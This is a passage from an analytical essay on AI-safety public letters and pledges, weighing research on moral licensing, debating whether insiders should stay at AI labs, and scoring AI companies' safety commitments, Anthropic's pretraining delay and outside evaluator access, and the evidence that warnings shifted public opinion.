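Teller was worried about an effect psychologists call *moral licensing*, in which one good act makes a person feel freer to behave worse afterwards. An early experiment found that people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for the next. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31, or about a third of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen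 person who has just done something good will behave worse than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

That estimate is probably too high, since published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two statistical methods. One gave an effect of −0.05, which is effectively zero, and the other gave 0.18. Two large sets of replications had found no effect, and a third, with 3,134 participants, had found an effect of 0.15.

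In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants.

| Effect of the good act | Original findings | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| People then behaved worse (licensing) | 73% | 8% |
| People then behaved better (consistency) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% is two of 25 findings, one of which was only marginally significant. The five cases of consistency concerned charity and the environment. One explanation for consistency is that people learn what they believe partly by watching what they do. An engineer who has signed a letter about AI risk may come to think of herself as someone who acts on that risk.

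Donnelly and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which good acts that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while those that did led to consistency. In another study, people behaved consistently if they saw the first act as a commitment, and licensed themselves if they saw it as progress. If those results hold, the physicists' pledge should have strengthened its signers' resolve, and a letter endorsed by the signers' employer is the kind most likely to become an excuse. But these are individual results from a literature that has replicated poorly, and Donnelly and colleagues say the conditions that produce each effect are not well understood.

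Licensing is still worth taking seriously for public letters because other people can see who signs. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, found a much larger effect when other people were watching (0.65) than when they were not (0.13), before correcting for publication bias. Unlike someone filling in an online survey, who has no reputation at stake, a signer whose colleagues have all seen her name may feel that she has nothing left to prove.

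These findings are hard to apply to career decisions. Participants in the experiments spend a few minutes judging imaginary job applicants or deciding how much to give to charity. The act most like signing a letter was endorsing Barack Obama before making a hiring decision, and that is not among the licensing effects that replicated. Someone thinking of leaving an AI company has months to decide and may have a mortgage, a visa and friends on her team to consider. She also chose to sign, whereas experimenters assign the good act at random.

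Even a small effect could matter if it transferred, because few people are close to resigning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 worried employees would resign if they had never seen a letter, and willingness to resign follows a bell curve. If signing lowered everyone's willingness by 0.18 standard deviations, the number resigning would fall to 34, while an increase of the same size would bring it to 71. The experiments are too weak to show which is closer to the truth.

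### Who may give the warning

David Sacks in effect called Altman and Amodei hypocrites when he told them to slow down if they were so frightened. But a person who has a sound strategic reason for not stopping alone, and who asks for a rule that would also bind them, is not a hypocrite.

But even a real hypocrite can be right. A father who smokes has little standing to scold his daughter for smoking, but he can still tell her that it causes cancer. Scolding her presumes that he holds himself to the same standard, whereas the truth of the warning depends only on what smoking does to lungs. Whether an AI system could escape its developers' control likewise depends on the system and its safeguards, not on the career of the person giving the warning. Listeners who have only the speaker's word may reasonably consider his conduct, but if he publishes test results that others can repeat, they can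 judge his claim by those instead.

A person who builds the technology loses some standing to blame a rival laboratory for racing, or to ask junior colleagues for a sacrifice she will not make. Jacob Coxon had more authority to call two companies irresponsible after he had left both.

She may also have a stronger duty to warn than anyone else. A car maker who knows that the brakes fail and keeps selling the car behaves badly, but he would behave worse if he also kept quiet.

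Teller thought that accidentally working out "this dreadful thing" gave scientists no special say in how to use it. He believed that decision belonged to the people as a whole, and that scientists should work only to let them know the facts. Szilard thought the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility. Both views imply that the people who build a technology should tell the public what they know about it. Teller's principle also puts a useful limit on a signature's authority, because AI researchers know better than most people whether they can monitor their newest model, but not whether six months is the right length for a pause.

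### Staying and leaving

The best argument for staying at a company is that if a worried safety researcher resigns, the company may well train the same model on the same date, with someone less worried checking it. She would also lose access to the internal results that make her warnings worth hearing. This argument is strong for people whose work makes models safer and who have the influence to delay one, but weak for people whose work mainly makes models more capable, as Coxon's did, because an equally skilled replacement would not make the model any less safe.

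The best argument for leaving begins with the fact that everyone at the company can justify staying by saying a replacement would be worse. Thousands of people who reason this way can together build something that most of them fear. They are also harder to replace than this reasoning assumes, since companies pay so much to hire them. If enough of the best researchers left, the work would slow down.

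People can also stay in a job after their reason for staying has gone. Szilard had worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. By the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he was asking himself what the work was for, but he stayed on as chief physicist in Chicago. The belief that someone worse will get there first is even harder to give up, because it nearly always applies to someone.

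People who leave may also get a better hearing. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, disagreed with the plan to use the bomb without warning. He resigned on 1 July 1945 and then argued to Truman in person against invading Japan, which none of Szilard's signers managed to do. He did not change the decision either, and his rank gave him easier access to the White House than a junior chemist had.

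An employee who stays can guard against gradually compromising her principles by saying in advance what would make her leave. Samuel Allison, a senior physicist from Los Alamos, did this in a speech in September 1945. He said that if the wartime secrecy did not end, he would give up atomic energy and study the colour of butterflies. Colonel Nichols promptly flew to Chicago to ask the physicists to keep quiet for a little while. Allison could worry the Army because he was still in a position to quit and had said what would make him do it.

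## Checking whether companies do what they said

Samuel Allison named the event that would make him quit, so anyone could have checked later whether it had happened and whether he had quit. Most AI companies' promises are harder to check, and need some work before an outsider can tell whether the company has kept them.

An observer first looks for a promise specific enough to check, such as "we will publish a safety framework by May" rather than "we take safety seriously." Before looking at the evidence, she should fix the deadline and what the company must have done by then for the promise to count as kept. Otherwise she will be tempted to pick a standard that gives the answer she expected. She then looks for evidence that the company does not control and scores the promise. She also keeps a dated copy of the wording, because companies revise their promises and the new version may be easier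 to keep.

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. In May the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the revised framework in August. This promise was simple to check because anyone could see from the company's website that xAI was about three months late. Judging whether the framework was any good requires a different standard.

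### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report what the models can and cannot do, and to protect the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies did not promise to slow down, but the study shows how hard it is to score even modest promises.

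Because the White House had not specified what would count as success, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator was whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To meet this indicator, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection did so.

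OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%, and no company met all 30 indicators.

Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. Roughly half the final scores were ones, so two people giving ones at random half the time would have agreed on about half the scores. The agreement is respectable, but the team had to settle the other 117 scores by discussion, often because the commitment was vague.

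The scores depend heavily on what each company chose to publish. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own disclosures up to the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis, and gave a zero wherever they found nothing adequate. They argue that this is fair because a company can raise its score by publishing more. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a zero doesn't show that a company broke its word. A company with excellent security that it keeps quiet about gets the same score as one with poor security. A score of one is also weaker evidence of compliance than it looks, since it relies on the company's own account.

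Some companies scored higher because of promises that did not apply to them. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%. Other companies may have lost points over promises that did not apply to them. Eleven of the 16 got zero for protecting model weights, a promise that Wang and colleagues admit hardly suits companies that build few models.

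A hypothetical company illustrates how much these choices matter. It meets 10 indicators and clearly fails to meet 2, another 4 do not apply, and it has published nothing on the other 14.

| How the observer counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Silence as failure, inapplicable promises as kept | 14 of 30, or 47% |
| Silence as failure, inapplicable promises left out | 10 of 26, or 38% |
| Silence left out, inapplicable promises left out | 10 of 12, or 83% |
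| Silence left out, inapplicable promises as kept | 14 of 16, or 88% |

The company has done the same things in every row. An observer who wants to be fair to the company could report all three counts (kept, broken and unknown) so that readers can see how large the unknown count is.

Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers also report two different averages for protecting weights, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two points out of three, so the average could not be more than 21%.

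### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. This is one of the few times the industry has agreed in writing to stop under some conditions.

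In March 2025, METR, which tracks the frameworks, counted twelve companies that had published one. That is 60% of the 20 signatories, or 55% without xAI, which had published only its draft. In its tracker, the Midas Project also grades what the frameworks contain, which takes more judgement than checking whether they exist. The promise to stop is even harder to score, because each company sets its own thresholds, measures its own risks and decides whether its precautions are good enough.

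For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on how safe their practices are, whether or not the companies promised to follow them. A company that promised very little could therefore keep every promise and still get a low grade. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition, a C+. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which includes its plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Companies with low grades may complain of bias because the institute also organised the pause letter, but the panel's reasons are public, so anyone can dispute them.

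### When the promise itself changes

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to make them safe. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

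That may be true, and a company that thought it was in a prisoner's dilemma would conclude the same. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so if the argument is good now, it was nearly as good then. The company received credit for its promise for two and a half years, then withdrew the promise when keeping it might have begun to hurt its business.

Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause is hard to score. Under its current policy, the company has done nothing wrong by not pausing. To show that it broke the old policy, an observer would need evidence that it had reached the point at which it should have paused. It makes sense to record the promise as withdrawn, with the date and the company's reason, and to count withdrawals separately from promises kept and broken. It also makes sense to check whether the company made the same promise elsewhere. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments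 too, and its current policy arguably falls short of them because it makes a pause depend on how far ahead the company is.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially altered. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it reached the goal on 6 October. When it removed the goal from its current list on 19 October, it kept the original text and target date online. Outsiders can therefore see that Anthropic did not weaken the goal before declaring success, but they have to trust that it succeeded, since Anthropic built the system and ran the comparison.

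### Public positions and later conduct

Many calls for restraint contain no promise, so observers compare speakers' requests with their later actions. This is less clear-cut than checking whether someone kept a promise, and observers who read a request too broadly can easily find a contradiction that isn't there.

Musk is the usual example of a signatory who appears hypocritical. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the pause letter, announced the company in July and presented its first model, Grok, in November. He probably did not breach the letter's terms, because it asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own tests. He still built a competitor during the months when he wanted the leading laboratories to pause, as one would expect if he had signed in order to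 catch up.

Musk said in July that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. A sincere person might say the same, but Musk had registered the company before the letter appeared, so he can't have started it only because the pause had failed.

Dates also matter in OpenAI's case. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement at the end of May 2023, and three weeks later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The company had sent European officials a paper in September 2022, about eight months before Altman signed, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and objecting to rules that might have put all general-purpose AI in that category. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views, and that both the draft law and its own public statements had changed since.

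The lobbying paper doesn't contradict the statement, which didn't ask for any law. It also came eight months earlier and concerned a much weaker model than GPT-4. Altman's testimony to the US Senate in mid-May is a better comparison, because he proposed licences for the most capable models. Wanting licences for future models is consistent with wanting light rules for GPT-3. But about a week after testifying, he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. Someone who wants regulation may still object to a badly drafted law, but the objection would have been more convincing if OpenAI had offered Europe an equally strict alternative.

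Timing is a weaker excuse for Anthropic's draft federal bill. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that any power to override state law "should be surgical". According to The Decoder, the company wanted Congress to override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill to Congress, and the full 37-page draft leaked three days later.

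According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have replaced state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Critics said this would override parts of SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had endorsed the year before.

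The draft can fairly be judged by the standard Anthropic set in June, that federal rules should be at least as strict as the state rules they replace. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have removed. If he is right, the draft probably failed the test. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would change the language on state law, and by the end of November Dario Amodei had written that federal law should be a minimum.

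The draft may have been an opening bid, or staff in Washington may have been more willing to bargain than their chief executive. The company may also have changed its position because it was caught. The next bill it supports should help show which explanation is right, if someone outside the company sees the text before it becomes law. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself has no bill, sponsor or committee yet.

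### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei also described what Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law. These claims are a good case to examine because they are recent and fairly specific. Most of the evidence for them comes from Anthropic.

| Anthropic's claim | What outsiders can see | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January | It told investors in October about a delay | The original date, the new one and the reason |
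| It has paused general release of new frontier models | Whether a new model goes on sale | Whether a model was ready to sell |
| It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Nothing yet | When the 14 days start, and what staff do with the model |
| It is moving more than 100 further employees to safety work | Perhaps a few job titles | Who moved, and what they do now |

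The delay is set at "at least six weeks" and comes with a promise that can be checked, that pretraining will not begin before January. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic needed the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said the delay was not a response to any safety or security incident, and promised to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

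A pretraining run that starts on 1 January has been delayed by at least six weeks only if it was originally planned for 20 November or earlier. Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original date. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside will see training start either, so the company is the only source for both dates in the delay it asks people to measure.

The best evidence is Anthropic's October S-1, which put the delay at more than a month. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in the filing that the delay was to better protect the weights from theft. This is still Anthropic's word, but investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so the company had a strong reason to be accurate. The filing also came five weeks before the essay, so Amodei can't have invented the delay for the essay. His explanation is somewhat broader than the one Tech Trenches took from the filing,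 because he cites alignment as well as theft.

A changed date doesn't show that anybody held back. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought a fake pause would be egregious enough for someone to blow the whistle. That is a reasonable argument against a wholly invented delay, especially at a company whose staff have resigned over safety. It works less well against Archimedes's suspicion, because employees would have nothing scandalous to reveal if the gap was part of the normal cycle.

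An outside evaluator could settle most of this by comparing two internal records, the training schedule as it stood in September and a log of what the company's chips were doing from November to January. The evaluator could publish the answer in a sentence without revealing anything useful to a rival. Until then, the delay is best treated as probably real but of unknown size. Even with these records, nobody could confirm before January that the company had kept to the delay.

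Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause in general releases was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. This pause is easier to observe, because everyone would know if Anthropic put a new frontier model on general sale. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its customers already had new models and can't tell how soon another would have followed.

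### The 14-day wait and the staff transfers

During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones, but they may use it immediately for research on alignment, security and safety. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He argues that even two weeks prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and says the company may lengthen its own wait.

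The 14-day figure is precise, but the other terms are not, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, when training has ended and which research counts as safety. The last of these is the hardest to decide because some research makes a model both safer and more useful, such as a better method for getting it to follow instructions. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge such cases but did not say that anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the new model, or publishes the record.

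Checking would not take much work if the record existed. Suppose staff ran 10,000 jobs on a new model during the two weeks and 2% of them broke the rule. An evaluator who read a random sample of 150 jobs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that broke the rule. She would need to know that the record was complete, and to understand each job well enough to recognise capabilities research labelled as something else. Anthropic could also help by stating publicly when each wait began and ended.

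A company may keep its promise without changing much. During the two weeks, researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvements over it. If the company would have spent two weeks testing the new model before giving it to everyone anyway, they lose nothing. An observer therefore needs to know how long staff typically waited for new models before the rule was introduced.

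The claim about staff transfers is the hardest to check, though the transfers may be Anthropic's biggest sacrifice. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic employees in July, so 100 people are about 2% of the staff, but probably a much larger share of those who can train a frontier model.

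Amodei gave no deadline for the transfers and did not say how long people would stay in their new jobs. A company can also move people on paper by renaming their projects. To check this claim properly, somebody would have to ask a sample of the people who moved what they worked on before and after, then ask them again six months later. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, but without knowing how serious they were or how many remain, readers can't tell whether that number is reassuring or alarming. Amodei says it is representative of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

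### What METR found inside the company

METR has come closest to providing evidence outside Anthropic's control. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

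METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

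None of this shows that Anthropic broke a promise. It had not promised to slow down alone, and METR finished its work before the delay could have had any effect. But the estimate is a useful baseline. If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as they used to, and the delay stopped all improvement for six weeks, the company would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in that year as in an earlier one. The real reduction would be smaller, because Anthropic has delayed only the pretraining of one model. If METR repeats its assessment in 2027 and finds the same rate, the effect of Anthropic's pacing will have been too small to detect.

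Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, and METR reported that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and tell readers where these depended on missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development would show other companies how to go faster.

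McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it would also be convenient for a company protecting trade secrets, and readers can't tell which motive applies without the redacted text. They are in effect trusting METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has been willing to contradict the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of how people at the company used its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found that the models might plausibly have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company checking its own thresholds would be tempted to conclude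 that its models had not crossed them.

### How much access the evaluators got

On 12 September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that their access would be permanent. The promise had no deadline, but Anthropic acted on it quickly, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

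The terms were hard to settle. Reuters had reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A Reuters story on CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open.

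Under the agreement, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

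Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, has the lowest. Evaluators at that level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic's work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. That seems fair, though it depends on the employee. An engineer who trains models knows their architecture, but legal and sales staff presumably don't. The exclusions also matter more for some questions than for others. METR might need to see the architecture to judge whether a new technique makes a model harder to monitor, but not to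 find out when pretraining began.

Anthropic arguably kept most of its promise for one evaluator within five weeks. It is too early to say whether the access is permanent. METR is also not fully independent, because the companies choose who reviews them. A government agency or an industry body could assign evaluators instead. Anthropic proposed such a system in June to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators.

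METR's published reviews from the autumn were not done under the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. McCandlish described the work on the November assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators too. The six people now at Anthropic have not yet shown what they can publish. They could start with the date pretraining begins and the log of the first 14-day wait.

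## Judging whether a statement caused a change

Even if METR confirms that Anthropic delayed its training run, that will not show that a public call for restraint caused the delay. Anthropic told investors about the delay in October 2026, so Dario Amodei's November essay came too late to be the cause. His September essay came early enough, but the same worry could have produced both the essay and the delay.

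A statement's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it from indirect evidence. Suppose parents petition the council about traffic outside a school, and a month later cars are going more slowly. If speeds had been falling for a year, the petition may have added nothing. If roadworks have just begun, they are a likelier cause. Minutes in which councillors discuss the petition before voting for speed bumps would be good evidence that it mattered, though politicians sometimes cite a petition to justify what they had already decided. It would also help to know whether cars slowed down outside a similar school where nobody petitioned.

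A missing citation says less. A chief executive who slowed down because his staff had embarrassed him would probably give another reason.

### What followed the pause letter

No frontier company announced the six-month pause that the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted. In May of that year Google said publicly that it was training its next model, Gemini.

OpenAI's conduct looked a little more like compliance. In mid-April Sam Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". But he was criticising the letter at the time, and he did not present the wait as a concession. If OpenAI had already planned to wait, the letter did not change its schedule, though someone who knew only that no GPT-5 run began that spring might have credited the signatories.

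The letter's defenders make the broader claim that it changed public debate. Six months on, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credited it with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Voters then told pollsters they were worried, the White House got technology companies to make safety commitments, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, had by then put his hopes in the British government's AI summit that November. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the letter had backfired, though he had his own company to protect. He told Axios that the people who wrote it were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

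Max Tegmark told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter", and mentioned a new one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. One poll cannot show a change, and YouGov had already found 69% support for a six-month pause in early April, within days of the letter. Either the letter persuaded most Americans within a week, or most would have supported a pause if asked before it came out.

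Polls that repeat a question are more useful. The Pew Research Center has asked American adults several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Date | What happened | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Pew poll | 37% |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | Pew poll | 38% |
| March 2023 | OpenAI released GPT-4; the pause letter came out | |
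| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton left Google; the extinction statement came out | |
| August 2023 | Pew poll | 52% |

The share rose by one point in the 13 months before December 2022. At that rate it would have been just under 39% by August 2023, so the earlier trend doesn't explain about 13 points of the increase. The letter is one possible cause, but ChatGPT is a stronger candidate because it had been out for only about two weeks at the time of the December poll and had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January. To separate their effects, Pew would have had to ask its question every week that spring. Even then, it would have been hard to distinguish the letter's effect from that of GPT-4, which came out only eight days before the date on the letter.

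Fear of catastrophe had also risen before anyone signed the letter, so the letter can't have caused that increase. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015.

Americans' concern about AI hardly changed after 2023, so the rise that year seems to have been a one-time increase. Pew's figure was 50% in 2025. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracked American adults daily, found only a slight decline in their support for further development. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier polls and notes that concern consistently outweighs excitement, although many people feel both equally.

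The letter more plausibly influenced politicians, because some of them wrote about it. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They rejected some of the letter's more alarmist statements but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They also called for a global summit and promised rules for the most capable general-purpose models. But the European Commission had proposed the Act two years earlier, and member states were already discussing general-purpose AI in 2022, so the letter at most made those rules more urgent.

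The proposed pause came up at one of the hearings Tegmark was pleased about, the US Senate hearing of 16 May, where Altman testified alongside the scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. Senator Cory Booker remarked that nobody was pausing and that nobody could make them. But senators would very probably have summoned Altman without the letter, since his product had been in the news for six months.

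The extinction statement was also clearly cited. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech a few days before his November summit. The statement is a single sentence, which makes it much easier to quote than a letter with a list of demands.

The letter probably made some politicians more willing to discuss a slowdown, and gave them something to respond to. The evidence that it changed public opinion is much weaker.

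### What experiments show about warnings

Researchers can test the effect of a warning by showing it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others, though they cannot observe how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

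The experiment tested a common complaint about statements like the one on extinction, that they distract people from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Experiment 1 (3,000 people) | Experiment 2 (3,000 people) | Experiment 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
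| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the two figures for catastrophe and the +0.18 remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% level, chance alone would make three or four false ones look true. The −0.42 is the best evidence of distraction, but it narrowly missed significance, and there was no similar effect in the larger third experiment.

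So warnings raise concern about catastrophe, but only slightly. An increase of 0.28 is 7% of the scale's range. The participants' views may also have been hard to shift, because such headlines had been appearing for almost a year by February 2024, and the people most easily alarmed may already have been alarmed.

A respondent can rate both kinds of harm as serious without giving anything up, but ministers have limited time and funders have limited money. Institutions could therefore be distracted even if the public is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and lists agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention among the questions the experiments leave open.

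Studies without a control group report larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, so the results are weak evidence about the public at large. Still, if warnings mostly persuade people who have not thought about the subject before, that would help to explain why opinion shifted in 2023 and then stopped shifting.

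Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. People may say that something changed their minds just to be polite, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who hadn't seen the material.

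People can also agree with a warning that did not persuade them, and they may never act on it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement, and that many who disagreed thought other threats were more imminent. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

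### Whether the speaker matters

Most of these studies vary what people read rather than who is speaking. *Paper Summary* describes a before-and-after study of American and Dutch participants. Its materials included a video of Elon Musk's warnings and a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's. The two men said different things, so any difference in their effects could have come from the words or the speaker. A proper test would give the same words to different speakers. In one online experiment on AI's environmental effects, it hardly mattered whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist, but neither had a financial interest in AI.

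Medicine offers a better test of financial interest. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, asked 269 American doctors to judge invented drug trials and randomly varied the stated funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a drug company as when it was the National Institutes of Health.

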